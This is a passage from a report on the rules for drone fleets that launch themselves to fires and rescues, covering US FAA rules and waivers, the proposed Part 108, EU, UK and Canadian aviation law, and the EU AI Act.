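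These rules may change. NWCG (2025) announced an update to PMS 515 that April. It archived the group responsible for the standard on 1 July 2026, according to NWCG's *Interagency Fire Unmanned Aircraft Systems Subcommittee*. NWCG's website now describes all its publications as under revision.

NWCG lets each member agency decide whether to adopt its standards, so a city fire department may have more freedom on its own fires than on federal ones. Guidance from NWCG (2023) requires a federal agency's letter of approval for both the pilot and the aircraft before an outside organisation can fly drones on a federal fire. A power company whose sensors detected a fire on federal land could report it immediately, but couldn't send its own fleet into the federal operation without those letters.

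### City fire departments and search and rescue

For structure fires and other local emergencies, fire departments can use NFPA 2400, the National Fire Protection Association's standard for small drones in public safety. Its 2019 edition covers how to organise a drone programme, what its crews must be able to do, and how to maintain the aircraft. It sets separate qualifications for the remote pilot and for the visual observer, who helps watch the aircraft and the sky around it. These requirements suit a crew that brings a drone to a fire better than a drone that launches from an unattended box when a sensor goes off.

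Rescues at sea and searches for missing aircraft follow different guidance, the *International Aeronautical and Maritime Search and Rescue Manual*. The International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization publish it jointly. A search and rescue mission coordinator plans the search and assigns areas to ships and aircraft. An on-scene coordinator manages the work at the site, and an aircraft coordinator can take charge of keeping several aircraft safely apart.

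A drone fleet that launched after a distress call would have to fit into this plan. Suppose its software sends three drones to the caller's last known position, but the mission coordinator has worked out that the current has carried the boat north. The drones may search the wrong area and get in the way of a helicopter crossing it. They would be more useful if they launched towards a holding point and requested a search area from the coordinator on the way.

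Finnish researchers have been developing a plan for using drone swarms within an existing fire service. *Autonomous Drone Swarm Concept of Operations to Support Wildfire Management* (2026) draws on seven expert interviews, a literature study, a workshop and a feedback session. The semi-autonomous swarm helps fire brigades understand and suppress a wildfire, so the brigades remain the organisation that fights the fire. The study also includes a numerical experiment on managing the fleet, which can't show whether a busy commander would find the swarm helpful at a real fire.

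### Launching under a response plan

Fire services already send engines without making a new decision about each one. A chief decides in advance that a reported house fire, for example, gets three engines and a ladder truck. When a call comes in, the dispatch computer looks up the address and the type of emergency and lists the units to send. The crews haven't sent themselves, even though no chief considered this fire before they left.

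A service could pre-authorise camera drones in the same way to respond to smoke alarms in a certain forest on days of high fire danger. If software then launched one, this would technically be self-dispatch, because nobody ordered that flight. But it would not be the kind that worries incident commanders, because the service would have approved the launch in advance and the dispatch centre would know about it.

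This seems the best way to reconcile the two. The purpose of the dispatch rules is to make sure that the people running an emergency know what is coming and can direct it. A plan can achieve this without a person approving every take-off, provided that it is specific. For a forest district, it might look like this:

| What the plan must fix | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Area | The district's own forest, excluding land near the airfield |
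| Trigger | A tower camera's smoke score exceeds 0.6 on a day of high fire danger |
| Number of drones and their task | One camera drone, with no suppressant |
| Reasons not to launch | An aircraft is already working nearby, or nobody is available to answer the radio |
| Who is told | The dispatch centre and duty officer, before take-off |
| Who is responsible in flight | The duty remote pilot, who can cancel the launch or recall the drone |
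| Who takes over on arrival | The first fire officer on the scene, who can give the pilot a task or send the drone home |
| When the authority ends | When that officer takes command, or when the day's fire-danger rating falls |

The row on reasons not to launch is particularly important because, under a plan that lists only triggers, the drone would launch to a fire where three helicopters were already at work. The software therefore needs current information on other aircraft, and should keep the drone on the ground if the source of that information fails.

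The plan also has to separate the authority to approve launch conditions from the authority to end a flight. The Oregon Department of Forestry's *ODF Air Operations Policy* quotes the federal definition of operational control as authority over "initiating, conducting, or terminating a flight." A chief can approve the conditions for a launch months ahead, but someone must still be able to end the flight while it is under way. The State of Oregon's *Oregon Public Agency UAS Operations and Policy Manual Template*, a model policy for other agencies, gives the remote pilot final authority over safety, including the power to cancel a flight. To preserve that power, a service would need to alert the pilot before take-off and allow enough time to refuse.

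Deciding whom to tell can be hard. ASSURE's *Disaster Preparedness and Response Using UAS* (2022), a study by a group of universities commissioned by the Federal Aviation Administration, reviewed 38 disasters, surveyed 85 people and mapped the contacts between agencies in several emergencies, including a missing-person search in Vermont. It describes disaster response as involving complicated relationships between organisations and poor or absent communications. A plan that simply has the software "notify partners" is therefore likely to miss someone. The plan should list each dispatch centre and radio channel, and the service should test them.

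The survey is weaker evidence about services that are new to drones, because 68 of the 85 respondents worked for organisations that already had a drone programme. It is still a reason to practise the handover with neighbouring agencies before letting software start it.

### Where a drone differs from an engine

A fire engine brings an officer who can look at the smoke, call for more help and act as incident commander until someone more senior arrives. A drone can send back pictures, but someone has to decide what they mean for the response. If the drone's pilot is supervising several other flights from a distant office, there may still be nobody in command after the drone arrives.

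In AOPA's 2018 article *Here comes autonomy*, the fire department drone pilot Steve Rhode predicted that pilots would become automation specialists, more like incident commanders than individual firefighters. This reasonably describes the skills they would need, though they wouldn't have a commander's authority over crews on the ground. They would also need to understand fire. In *Update to Unmanned Aircraft System Pilot (UASP) Position*, Woodwick (November 2025) proposed adding the course for Firefighter Type 1, a level above the basic one, and an annual safety refresher to the requirements for NWCG drone pilots. Pilots would still need this training if software did more of the flying, and may need it more if they are the first people to see the fire.

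The fire chief's authority over engines also doesn't extend to airspace. A chief can put a drone on the response plan, but can't use the plan to give it priority over a helicopter or waive the need for an aerial supervisor's clearance. The fire service would have to agree on launch conditions with the airspace managers, and that agreement might cover only the period before the first crewed aircraft approaches.

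The alarms may differ too. Engines mostly respond to calls from people, who have at least seen or smelled something. In the sensor network from the earlier example, only about 4% of alarms came from real fires. An engine plan applied unchanged to those alarms would send drones out about five times a day, mostly to false alarms, and each flight would use airspace and some of the pilot's attention.

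Finally, an incident may have no use for the drone, even if the alarm was correct. NWCG advises pilots to check how busy the incident is before they request clearance, because the drone mission may not be a priority. An engine crew that arrives at such a time can wait at a staging area for an assignment with almost no inconvenience to anyone, but a small drone has perhaps 20 minutes of battery and has to wait in airspace that other aircraft are using.

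## What United States aviation rules require of the pilot

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the conditions under which a drone on a fire department's response plan may fly. American fire departments have two main options. They can fly under Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers small drones, or as government operators under Part 91, the general flight rules that crewed aircraft also follow. Both assume that every flight has a pilot. The FAA has also proposed new rules, Part 108, under which an organisation would take over much of the pilot's responsibility.

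### Part 107

Part 107 places most duties on one person, the remote pilot in command. Section 107.19 makes the remote pilot "directly responsible for" the flight and "the final authority" over it. According to the State of Oregon's model policy, whoever flies must hold a remote pilot certificate or be directly supervised by someone who does, and the drone must be inspected before flight.

Several other sections restrict what a fleet can do:

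- Section 107.31 requires the pilot to be able to see the drone throughout the flight, with no aid except glasses or contact lenses.
- Section 107.35 forbids anyone to act as remote pilot for "more than one unmanned aircraft at the same time".
- Section 107.39 restricts flights over people who are not taking part in the operation.
- Section 107.23 forbids dropping an object in a way that creates "an undue hazard to persons or property".

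Without a waiver, a department that wanted five drones over a ridge would need five remote pilots, each able to see their own drone. It also couldn't send a drone from a dock to a distant fire.

The FAA can waive the rules that require the pilot to keep the drone in sight, limit each pilot to one drone at a time, and restrict flying over people. The rest of Part 107 still applies under a waiver, so the pilot remains the final authority over the drone's operation, even when the drone is in another county.

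### First-responder waivers under Part 91

A fire department that qualifies as a public aircraft operator can use Part 91 instead. The main obstacle to BVLOS flight under Part 91 is section 91.113(b), which requires everyone operating an aircraft to stay vigilant "so as to see and avoid other aircraft". A drone has nobody on board to look out, so the department needs a waiver of that rule. The FAA may grant a certificate of waiver under *14 C.F.R. § 91.903* if it finds that the operation "can be safely conducted under the terms of that certificate".

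The FAA has a faster process for applicants that are both public aircraft operators and public safety organisations, which federal law defines separately. A volunteer fire company organised as a private charity would need to check that it meets both definitions. Part 107 waivers are open to private operators too.

McNabb (2025), in *Major Breakthrough in Drone as First Responder (DFR) Waivers*, reports that in spring 2025 the FAA replaced its older certificate of authorization for first-responder drone programmes with a simpler certificate of waiver. According to an August article by DroneXL (2026), the FAA granted 976 waivers for first-responder flights between 2018 and April 2025, or about 12 a month. It then approved more than 1,000 agencies in the ten months to February 2026, or about 100 a month.

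These numbers measure permission to fly, and some of the agencies may not yet have a dock or a pilot on duty. Fire services are a minority of these agencies. Of 25 consecutive entries on the FAA's list of 1,600, 21 are police departments or sheriff's offices and two are fire services, in San Bernardino County, California, and St. Tammany Parish, Louisiana. The list also includes the fire departments of Atlanta and Philadelphia.

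*Streamlined FAA 91.113 Waiver for Public Safety UAS Operations*, a summary by the Chinese drone maker DJI, describes two versions of the waiver. One allows flights up to 200 feet (about 60 metres) close to obstacles such as buildings, where crewed aircraft rarely fly. The other allows flights up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) if the department has an acceptable system for detecting and avoiding aircraft. The drone must have a pre-programmed return-home function and may fly no faster than 87 knots. If it flies away out of control, the pilot must contact the air traffic control facility responsible for that airspace.

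The 200-foot version suits a building fire much better than a forest fire. A drone at that height over an open hillside may have no obstacle to shelter beside, and smoke or a ridge could hide the far side of the fire. The 400-foot version would give the drone a better view, but the department would have to pay for the detection system.

In April 2026 the FAA published another option, a waiver process described in *Implementing Section 927 Waiver Process for Certain Unmanned Aircraft Operations* (2026). PolicyRisk's *FAA Eases Drone Rules with Faster Waiver Process Rollout* lists disaster relief, first response, and search and rescue among the uses the agency will consider. Applicants would still have to show that the flight doesn't adversely affect safety, or that it is as safe as a flight under the ordinary rule.

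### Approval during an emergency

A department's standing waiver may not be enough once a fire becomes a major incident, because the FAA can impose a temporary flight restriction to protect the helicopters and air tankers working there. The department can ask for a Special Government Interest (SGI) approval to fly inside the restricted area, or to do something else that its existing permission doesn't cover.

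The process starts with a request to the System Operations Support Center, an FAA office that takes requests around the clock. FAA's *Special Governmental Interest (SGI) Addendum* limits the process to operators who already fly under Part 107 or hold an active FAA authorisation. A government body must also fly or sponsor the mission. If the FAA agrees, it amends the operator's existing permission to cover that operation. If it refuses, Alaska DOT&PF, the state's transportation department, tells operators not to fly outside their existing permission, though they can amend the request.

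The FAA's manual for pilots says that approval can take "a matter of minutes". Although this is fast for a regulator, it is slow for a fleet that dispatches itself. If the aim is to put a fire out within ten minutes of ignition, a five-minute approval uses half of that time.

A newly detected fire will usually have no flight restriction over it, so the first drone may be able to launch under its standing waiver. A second drone launched half an hour later may need SGI approval if the FAA has restricted the airspace by then. Launch software that checks for restrictions only when the alarm comes in could send the second drone without permission.

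FAA staff say too many departments learn how SGI works only during a disaster. Zoldi's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* reports that they urge departments to create their accounts and test their access beforehand. A department with a dock should also decide who will make the request overnight.

### One pilot with several drones

Zoldi reports on a talk by John Meehan of the FAA about flying several drones with one pilot. The agency had already approved this for some delivery and farming work, but was reviewing public-safety applications case by case and typically limiting them to about four drones per pilot. The limit depends on the automation, the complexity of the mission and how people interact with the system. An applicant has to show that going from one drone to three doesn't make a mid-air collision or an injury on the ground more likely.

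The same limit appears in products on sale. In March, DroneXL (2026) described a multi-drone approval for public safety using aircraft from Skydio, an American manufacturer. Skydio's *Scaling DFR* (2026) says the multi-drone feature is "live and rolling out to agencies", with up to four drones per pilot. Skydio's *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* gives the example of a pilot on a long mission who summons a second drone, so a person still orders the launch.

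Some private security firms have a higher limit. FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026), issued to Enhanced Patrol of Tennessee, allows one remote pilot to operate up to six drones from August 2026 to January 2030. The pilot can be anywhere in the continental United States. The conditions show what the FAA wanted in return:

| Subject | Condition in Enhanced Patrol's waiver |
|---|---|
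| Route | The pilot plans it with waypoints before the flight, and the drone follows it automatically. Manual flight is allowed when necessary. |
| Area | An electronic fence keeps each drone within the property or right of way named in the application. |
| Height | Generally 200 feet, or 100 feet above a nearby obstacle up to 400 feet. Flights up to 400 feet elsewhere need observers or an aircraft-detection system. |
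| One drone failing | The failure must not interfere with the others. Each drone has an independent system that can end its flight safely. |
| Warnings | The control station alerts the pilot to degraded performance, a breach of the fence, a lost link or an intruding aircraft. |
| People below | No flight over open-air crowds, and no hovering or loitering over people outside the operation. |
| Stopping | Flights must cease as soon as safely possible if people or property are in danger. |

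These conditions suit a warehouse patrol, but several would hinder an emergency fleet. A fire can spread past a property line. A search drone that found an injured walker would normally hover above them, which this waiver would forbid if the walker counted as a non-participant. Pre-planned routes also make it hard for software to send one drone to a new hot spot and give its old sector to another. A fire department would need different terms, and the FAA might well allow fewer drones in exchange.

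A limit on drones in the air isn't a limit on drones in docks. Sunflower Labs, another security company, also has approval for six drones in flight per pilot. It calculates that one pilot could support at least 18 installed systems, according to Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*. Each drone can fly for up to eight hours a day, so three of them can share one place in the air over 24 hours:

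6 × (24 ÷ 8) = 18

The calculation works for patrols that the company can schedule, but several fires can start at once. If lightning triggered all 18 docks within a few minutes, 12 drones would have to stay on the ground or be assigned to another pilot, and a person or a computer would have to choose which six to launch.

The ratio is also a legal maximum, so it doesn't show that one person can supervise six drones well. Experiments on fan-out address that question.

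### Whether a pilot must order each launch

Parts 107 and 91 require the pilot to prepare before take-off, but they don't explicitly require a person to press the launch button. Under section 107.15, the remote pilot must check that the drone is in a condition for safe operation "prior to each flight". Section 91.103 requires the pilot in command to become familiar with "all available information concerning that flight" before beginning it.

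The waiver for Enhanced Patrol applies the Part 107 duty to docks. Any dock must let the pilot determine remotely that the drone is safe to fly. It must also let the pilot "clear the immediate flight area and assess weather conditions at the dock location". The waiver's provisions on docks and launch areas don't specify who gives the launch command, but a takeoff before the pilot made these checks would breach the waiver.

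Software can still do most of the preparation, such as selecting the drone, loading a route, opening the dock and showing the camera view on the pilot's screen. If the drone then waits for the pilot to confirm that the area is clear, a human is in the loop for the launch, although the pilot may not know whether the alarm is real.

A countdown that ends in take-off unless the pilot cancels it is much harder to reconcile with the rules, because a pilot who doesn't cancel may have made the checks and decided to let the drone go, or may have been distracted. A department could argue that inspecting every dock at the start of a shift is enough. That argument seems weak for the second flight of the day, and a morning inspection can't show whether a child is standing beside the dock at noon.

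A pilot supervising a fleet has more checks to do. If each check took 15 seconds (an invented figure), a pilot launching four drones one after another would need a minute, in which a drone flying at 15 metres a second could cover 900 metres. The department could reduce the delay by launching the nearest drone first and checking the others while it flies.

Current American rules allow something close to self-dispatch but leave the last step to a pilot. A department that wants software to take that step too would be wise to get the FAA's agreement in writing.

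### The proposed Part 108

The FAA published its proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, on 7 August 2025. It would replace case-by-case permission with standing rules for low-altitude flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. The law firm Pillsbury gives the ceiling as 400 feet.

An operator would apply for either a permit or a certificate. A permit would cover less risky work with less FAA oversight. DRONELIFE (2025) lists eight permit categories, including "civic interest", which includes public safety. A certificate would cover riskier flights, depending on factors such as the drone's weight and speed and the area below. AirData, a drone software company, includes highly automated, complex missions in this group and says that certificate holders would need a safety management system, an organised way to find and reduce hazards.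 A fleet that chose its own fires and dropped suppressant would probably need a certificate, even if a single camera drone needed only a permit.

DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) reports that the proposed Part 108 would limit the size of an operator's fleet but would not cover flights under Parts 91 and 107. A fire department could therefore keep its public aircraft waiver and ignore the new rules, while a company flying for several departments might prefer a civic-interest permit.

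Two new roles would divide the remote pilot's job:

| | Operations supervisor | Flight coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Overall safety of every flight | Oversight of individual drones in flight |
| Authority | Final authority over the operation of all the drones | Monitors flights in real time and intervenes when needed |
| Number of drones | The operator's whole fleet | Several at once |

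The supervisor would qualify through training, experience or expertise. According to Pilot Institute, a training company, the FAA wouldn't certify the supervisor's qualification, and the operator would have to make sure the supervisor was suitable. The flight coordinator's job is closer to a traditional pilot's, but wouldn't require the formal certificate that crewed aviation requires. The coordinator would also have limited access to the aircraft. The proposal uses the term "simplified user interaction" for designs in which software flies the aircraft and a person has a small set of commands.

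A coordinator who can tell a drone to hold, land or return has a real veto over the flight, but may be unable to steer the drone around a falling tree and would have to rely on the software for that.

The coordinator AirData describes is on the loop during the flight. If the final rule keeps that role and doesn't require a person to check anything before take-off, an operator could let software launch the drones while a coordinator watched. The operator would still need someone in the control room who could intervene.

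### Moving responsibility from the pilot to the organisation

DRONELIFE presents the change as a practical improvement. Part 107 holds an individual responsible even when that person flies for a company, and waivers must be in one person's name. Enhanced Patrol's waiver, for example, names a "Responsible Person" who answers to the FAA for safe operations, keeps the list of pilots and makes sure they know the conditions.

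There are good reasons to move much of this responsibility to the organisation. A remote pilot on a night shift didn't choose the detection software, set its threshold or decide how many docks to supervise. If a rushed software update sends a drone into the wrong valley, the organisation could have prevented it more easily than the pilot. An inspector can also examine an organisation's maintenance and staffing before anything goes wrong. The FAA expects this shift to continue. *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) says that the aim of automation in aviation is to "reduce reliance on individual decisions and actions".

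The change could also make it harder to find anyone who made the decision. Suppose software launches a drone at a dust cloud and the drone forces a helicopter to turn away. The coordinator was watching three other flights, the supervisor approved the launch rule in spring, and the manufacturer trained the model. The operator would answer to the FAA, but none of these people would have judged that particular launch. In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, former airline dispatcher Michelle Duquette criticises ambiguous language in the proposal and calls for clearer roles and more accountability from anyone who makes operational decisions.

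Her objection is easier to address than the general worry about automation. The FAA could require the operator to record who approved each launch rule, who coordinated the flight and what that person could see, without returning every duty to a single pilot.

Day, writing for Autonomy Global as its public-safety ambassador, welcomes the prospect of commercial and public-safety operators sharing flight data, but warns that smaller agencies are "tragically underfunded". A volunteer fire company may have trouble paying for one drone, let alone a supervisor, a coordinator and a subscription to a traffic service. If it hired a contractor instead, the contractor's supervisor would become the final authority over the flight, and the fire chief would need a contract that specified who could order the drone to return.

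### The dispute over right of way

Most of the argument about Part 108 has concerned crewed aircraft. Drones ordinarily have to give way to them. Under the proposal, a Part 108 drone would have priority unless one of several exceptions applied. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) lists them:

- The crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position, through a system called ADS-B Out or an approved alternative.
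- The flight is in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busier airports.
- The crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.
- The flight is over an area in the FAA's highest population category.

The proposal makes practical sense because a drone can receive a broadcast much more easily than it can spot a small grey helicopter against a hillside. The rule would encourage every aircraft to carry a transmitter, but pilots without one would be worse off.

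The proposal would also give drones priority in "shielded areas", such as the space within 50 feet of a power line, even over aircraft that are broadcasting their position. The National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents crop-dusting pilots, calls this the most dangerous part of the proposal for low-flying crews, including those who fight fires.

Power lines start fires, so a water-dropping helicopter could plausibly meet a utility company's inspection drone near a power line. A temporary flight restriction should keep the drone out once the FAA imposes it. The danger is greater in the first minutes of the fire, when a self-dispatched drone is also most likely to be on its way. However the final rule assigns priority, a fire service could program its own drones to give way to every crewed aircraft.

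More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments the FAA received in the first round concerned right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. In January 2026 the agency reopened comments for two weeks to get more views on right of way and on devices that broadcast an aircraft's position. AVweb's *FAA Declines Extension for Part 108 Comment Period* reports that the FAA refused to extend the two weeks because it feared delaying the final rule.

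The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal to issue a final rule, which made the deadline 7 December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final text had been with the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs since 10 July. The FAA had not published it by 3 December, so the new roles, the fleet limits and the right-of-way rule could still change.

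### The six decisions under current rules

Until the FAA issues a final Part 108, Parts 107 and 91 and the waivers determine what a person must do:

| Decision | What US aviation law requires of a person | Where it says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a signal as an incident | Nothing specific, because the flight rules don't cover the alarm | Who or what judges the alarm, and how often it may be wrong |
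| Launch | The pilot must check the drone before each flight under Part 107, or become familiar with the available information under Part 91 | Whether software may give the launch command once the pilot has finished |
| Enter the airspace over it | The pilot must avoid other aircraft as the rules or waiver require, and the operator must obtain any airspace approval | Whether the incident needs the drone |
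| Divide the work | Under Part 107, each pilot may fly one drone unless a waiver allows more | How software should assign tasks within the permitted number |
| Act on the scene | Under Part 107, nobody may allow a drop that creates an undue hazard | Whether a person must approve the target of each drop |
| Stop or leave | The pilot has final authority over the flight, and a waiver may require flights to cease when people are in danger | When to give up on a fire or a missing person if the flight itself is still safe |

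## Aviation rules in other countries, and laws on artificial intelligence

American law leaves open whether software may give the launch command. Aviation rules in Europe and Canada mostly concern whether a pilot can take over a drone in flight. Some laws and policies on artificial intelligence are more relevant to the launch, because they cover software that decides where to send help.

### Remotely piloted and autonomous flight

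The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) distinguishes remotely piloted aircraft from autonomous ones, in which a pilot can't intervene. Its international standards are for remotely piloted aircraft, which can include a fleet that launches itself.

ICAO's 2011 circular on unmanned aircraft also defines an autonomous operation, as a flight that a remotely piloted aircraft makes without pilot intervention. Read literally, this definition includes a flight on which the pilot sat at the controls but never needed to use them. The European Union's drone rules avoid this problem by basing the definition on whether the pilot is able to intervene. The consolidated text of 1 May 2025 has the same definition (EUR-Lex, 2025).

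The European definition doesn't specify how quickly the pilot must be able to act. A pilot who needs 40 seconds to find the right drone on a crowded screen has time to intervene during a 20-minute flight, but not before a drop that the software makes ten seconds after arrival. The flight as a whole might not count as autonomous even though the pilot couldn't intervene at its most dangerous moment.

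The EU's drone rules, adopted by the European Commission in 2019, divide flights into three categories. The "open" category requires the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight and forbids dropping material, so a self-dispatching fleet generally can't use it, whether or not its flights count as autonomous. Most such fleets would need an authorisation in the "specific" category, based on a risk assessment. The "certified" category covers the riskiest flights, including some over crowds.

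In the EU's specific category, an operator normally designates a remote pilot. For an autonomous operation, it must instead allocate the pilot's responsibilities and tasks for every phase of the flight. EU law therefore allows, in principle, a flight in which no pilot can intervene, but the operator still has to decide who will check the airspace beforehand and who will respond if something goes wrong. The proposed American Part 108 would divide the pilot's job in a similar way.

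Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, forbids pilotless aircraft from flying over another country without that country's special authorisation. Drones that launch themselves could therefore follow a fire across a border only if the neighbouring country had already agreed.

### Fire and rescue flights outside the EU rules

Much of this may not apply to a fire service. The EU's drone rules are based on Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the basic law on civil aviation safety. Article 2(3)(a) of that regulation, which appears in EASA's *Article 1* (2018), excludes aircraft "while carrying out" certain public tasks, including firefighting and search and rescue. It also excludes the equipment that controls those aircraft remotely.

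The word "while" means the exclusion depends on the task. A fire brigade's drone could be outside EU law during a fire but subject to it the next morning, when the brigade uses it to inspect the station roof.

Self-dispatch makes it harder to tell whether a flight counts as firefighting. If a false alarm sends a drone to a dust cloud, it seems sensible to count the flight as firefighting, because the service sent the drone to deal with a suspected fire. If only flights to real fires counted, nobody would know which law governed a flight until it was over. It is less clear whether a routine patrol with no alarm counts.

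Ownership may matter too. EASA's guidance, *Opt-In Article 2(6)*, describes the final group of excluded tasks as similar public-interest activities "by or on behalf of" a body with public powers. This probably covers a contractor flying for a fire brigade but not a power company using its own drones to protect its own lines, though the company could argue that putting out a fire is firefighting whoever does it.

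CCAA's *State Aircraft*, a page from the Croatian civil aviation agency, lists firefighting and search and rescue among the state activities outside the EU regulation. The agency applies a national ordinance on maintenance and airworthiness to aircraft of types that EASA normally regulates, but reports no regulation for other aircraft used in state activities. The page isn't specific to drones, and other Croatian laws may still restrict drone flights. A Croatian fire service would need to ask the national authority which rules apply, because an EU authorisation might be neither necessary nor sufficient.

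Member states can choose to apply EU rules to these flights instead, which EASA's *What are Opt-ins and Opt-outs?* (2019) calls an opt-in. One reason to opt in, according to a recital in EASA's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), is to improve safety, efficiency or interoperability (how easily different services can work together). A state can opt in for only some activities and some parts of the regulation.

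EASA's *List of Active Article 2(6) of Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2025) includes Poland's opt-in to EU aviation rules for firefighting from March 2019. The opt-in took effect before the Commission adopted its drone rules, so a Polish fire brigade would have to check whether it covers the regulation's part on unmanned aircraft. The list also records that the Netherlands partly opted out in February 2025, when it adopted its own rules for coastguard and search and rescue aircraft and no longer needed the EU provisions on air operations.

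States that don't opt in must still have due regard to the regulation's safety objectives and, where appropriate, keep these aircraft safely separated from others, but they can decide how. A particular fire brigade therefore can't tell whether it may use a fleet just from the manufacturer's claim that the fleet complies with EU drone rules.

### British emergency services

Britain kept both the exclusion and the definition of an autonomous operation when it left the EU. In *Police*, a parliamentary answer, junior transport minister Mather (2026) said the government had no plans to change the Air Navigation Order 2016 for police drones. Non-military state flights in the public interest are already exempt from the retained EU regulation, although their operators must follow key provisions of the order. The question was about the police, but the exclusion also covers fire and rescue.

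Despite the exemption, London Fire Brigade's *London Fire Commissioner UAS Operations Manual* places its drones under the order, the British version of the EU rulebook and an authorisation from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). The brigade accepts that the CAA can suspend, limit or revoke that authorisation. This arrangement is reasonable for a service that also trains and flies in busy airspace, but it means a brigade adding self-launch would probably have to persuade the CAA to permit it, whatever the exemption allows in theory.

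BVLOS flights are still moving from trials to ordinary use, and the police are further along than fire services. ADS's *CAA unlocks next stage in police uncrewed aircraft trials* reports that the CAA approved a new stage of trials by the National Police Air Service in October 2025, after reviewing a detailed safety case. These flights used temporarily reserved airspace, which can be arranged ahead of a trial with a known site and date, but not ahead of a fire.

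The CAA has also recorded a six-month trial of BVLOS drones alongside crewed aircraft, partly to find out whether the drones would be a cost-effective addition to emergency fleets. That trial is closer to what a fire service needs. *Transforming policing from above* describes a police operations manual with a risk model for state operators that the police developed with the CAA. A fire service could plausibly adapt the manual, though dropping water from a drone carries risks that a police camera drone doesn't have.

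Sophie O'Sullivan of the CAA told ADS that the regulator was working to make BVLOS flights safe for all airspace users by 2027. In July 2026 the CAA set out a wider plan for routine drone traffic in *Regulator sets out vision for scaling drone operations across UK airspace*. The plan covers the airspace and doesn't authorise any particular fleet.

British rules also bar remote pilots from flying close to an emergency response that is under way unless the responsible service permits it. The Civil Aviation Authority's guidance on that rule defines an emergency response effort as one in which "action is ongoing". A landowner's self-launched drone might reach an unreported fire before any response had begun, then need permission to stay once the first engine arrived. Its software would have no obvious way to detect the engine's arrival, so someone would have to enter that information.

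### Canada's change from immediate control to intervention

Canada had a stricter rule until April 2025. Section 901.32 of the Government of Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2019) prohibited autonomous drones and any others that the pilot was "unable to take immediate control" of. Since 1 April 2025, the section has banned only systems that are "not designed to allow pilot intervention in the management of a flight". The Government of Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations (SOR/96-433)* still had this wording in June 2026.

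The old rule depended on what the pilot could do at that moment, such as whether a pilot dealing with a fault on one of five drones could take immediate control of another. The new rule depends on the design, so a fleet can comply if each drone has a working override, even when the pilot is too busy to use it. A drone that flies home after losing its control link also fits the new rule more easily.

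Neither version requires anyone to approve a launch. A drone could take off by itself under section 901.32 if its pilot could then intervene. Other Canadian rules make this difficult, however. They appear in Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2025):

- Before an operation begins, the pilot must survey the site, including its obstacles, weather and nearby aircraft.
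- A pilot may fly up to five drones at once within sight, if the system is designed for this. Flying more than five, or more than one beyond sight, requires a special flight operations certificate.
- For an ordinary BVLOS flight, ground visibility must be at least three miles and the drone must stay clear of cloud.
- The organisation must designate a pilot-in-command for each routine BVLOS operation.

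The site survey is the main obstacle to self-launch. A fire service could survey a whole forest district before the season, but the survey must also cover nearby aircraft and the weather forecast, which change by the hour. A duty pilot could update this information at the start of a shift and again when an alarm arrives. If software did all this, the service would have to convince Transport Canada, the federal transport department, that the pilot had made the determination.

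The visibility rule is also poorly suited to fires, because smoke can easily cut visibility below three miles. A drone can fly in worse conditions if its maker has declared that the system meets the relevant technical standard and its manual permits such flights, or if the operator has a special certificate.

Canada's routine BVLOS rules cover uncontrolled airspace away from towns. Medium drones (25 to 150 kilograms) must stay at least one kilometre from any populated area, defined as an area with more than five people per square kilometre. Small drones can fly closer to towns and over sparsely populated land. A medium drone carrying suppressant may therefore need a special certificate to fly at the edge of a village, where putting a fire out quickly would be most valuable.

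A drone can also fly out of sight without meeting the full BVLOS requirements in a "sheltered" operation, where it stays close to a building or other structure. But the pilot and control station must be at the take-off site during take-off, so a launch from an unattended dock doesn't qualify.

Canada makes some exceptions for emergencies. Its ban on flying inside an emergency security perimeter doesn't apply to firefighting or saving lives, and government organisations don't pay for special certificates for emergency response. These exceptions don't waive the certificate. Applying for one requires a detailed plan and a risk assessment, so a fire service would have to get its certificate well before an alarm.

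### Whether the EU AI Act covers a self-launching drone

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act regulates software according to its intended use. Annex III lists uses that are normally high-risk. Point 5(d) covers software that evaluates emergency calls from people, and AI intended "to dispatch, or to establish priority in the dispatching of, emergency first response services", including police, firefighters and medical aid.

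The act doesn't treat a system that only follows rules written by people as AI, so it probably doesn't cover a drone that launches whenever a sensor passes a set temperature. A model that recognises smoke in a camera image is AI. If the model's output determines whether a drone launches, it also matters whether the drone counts as an emergency first response service.

There are good reasons to think that software that dispatches firefighting drones is high-risk under point 5(d) of Annex III to the EU's AI Act. A drone that a fire brigade sends to put out a fire is doing a firefighter's job, and if the software has three alarms and one loaded drone, it also has to decide which fire gets help first. According to the act's recitals, dispatch systems are high-risk because they make decisions in situations critical to people's lives, health and property. That reason applies equally when the responder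 is a drone. The second part of point 5(d), which covers dispatch, doesn't require an emergency call, so an alarm from a gas sensor could be enough.

A manufacturer could reply that point 5(d) is about sending people, and that a camera drone, much like a camera on a tower, helps a dispatcher decide whether to send firefighters. The manufacturer could also rely on Article 6(3), which exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, such as those that only do a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. The manufacturer would have to document why the exemption applied.

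The reply is fairly convincing if the scout drone sends pictures to a dispatcher who is sending an engine anyway. It is much weaker if the dispatcher waits for the scout to confirm the fire. The software can then delay the engine by rejecting the alarm or sending the scout somewhere else first, so it materially influences the human decision. A drone that drops suppressant or delivers a flotation device is itself the help, so point 5(d) seems to apply.

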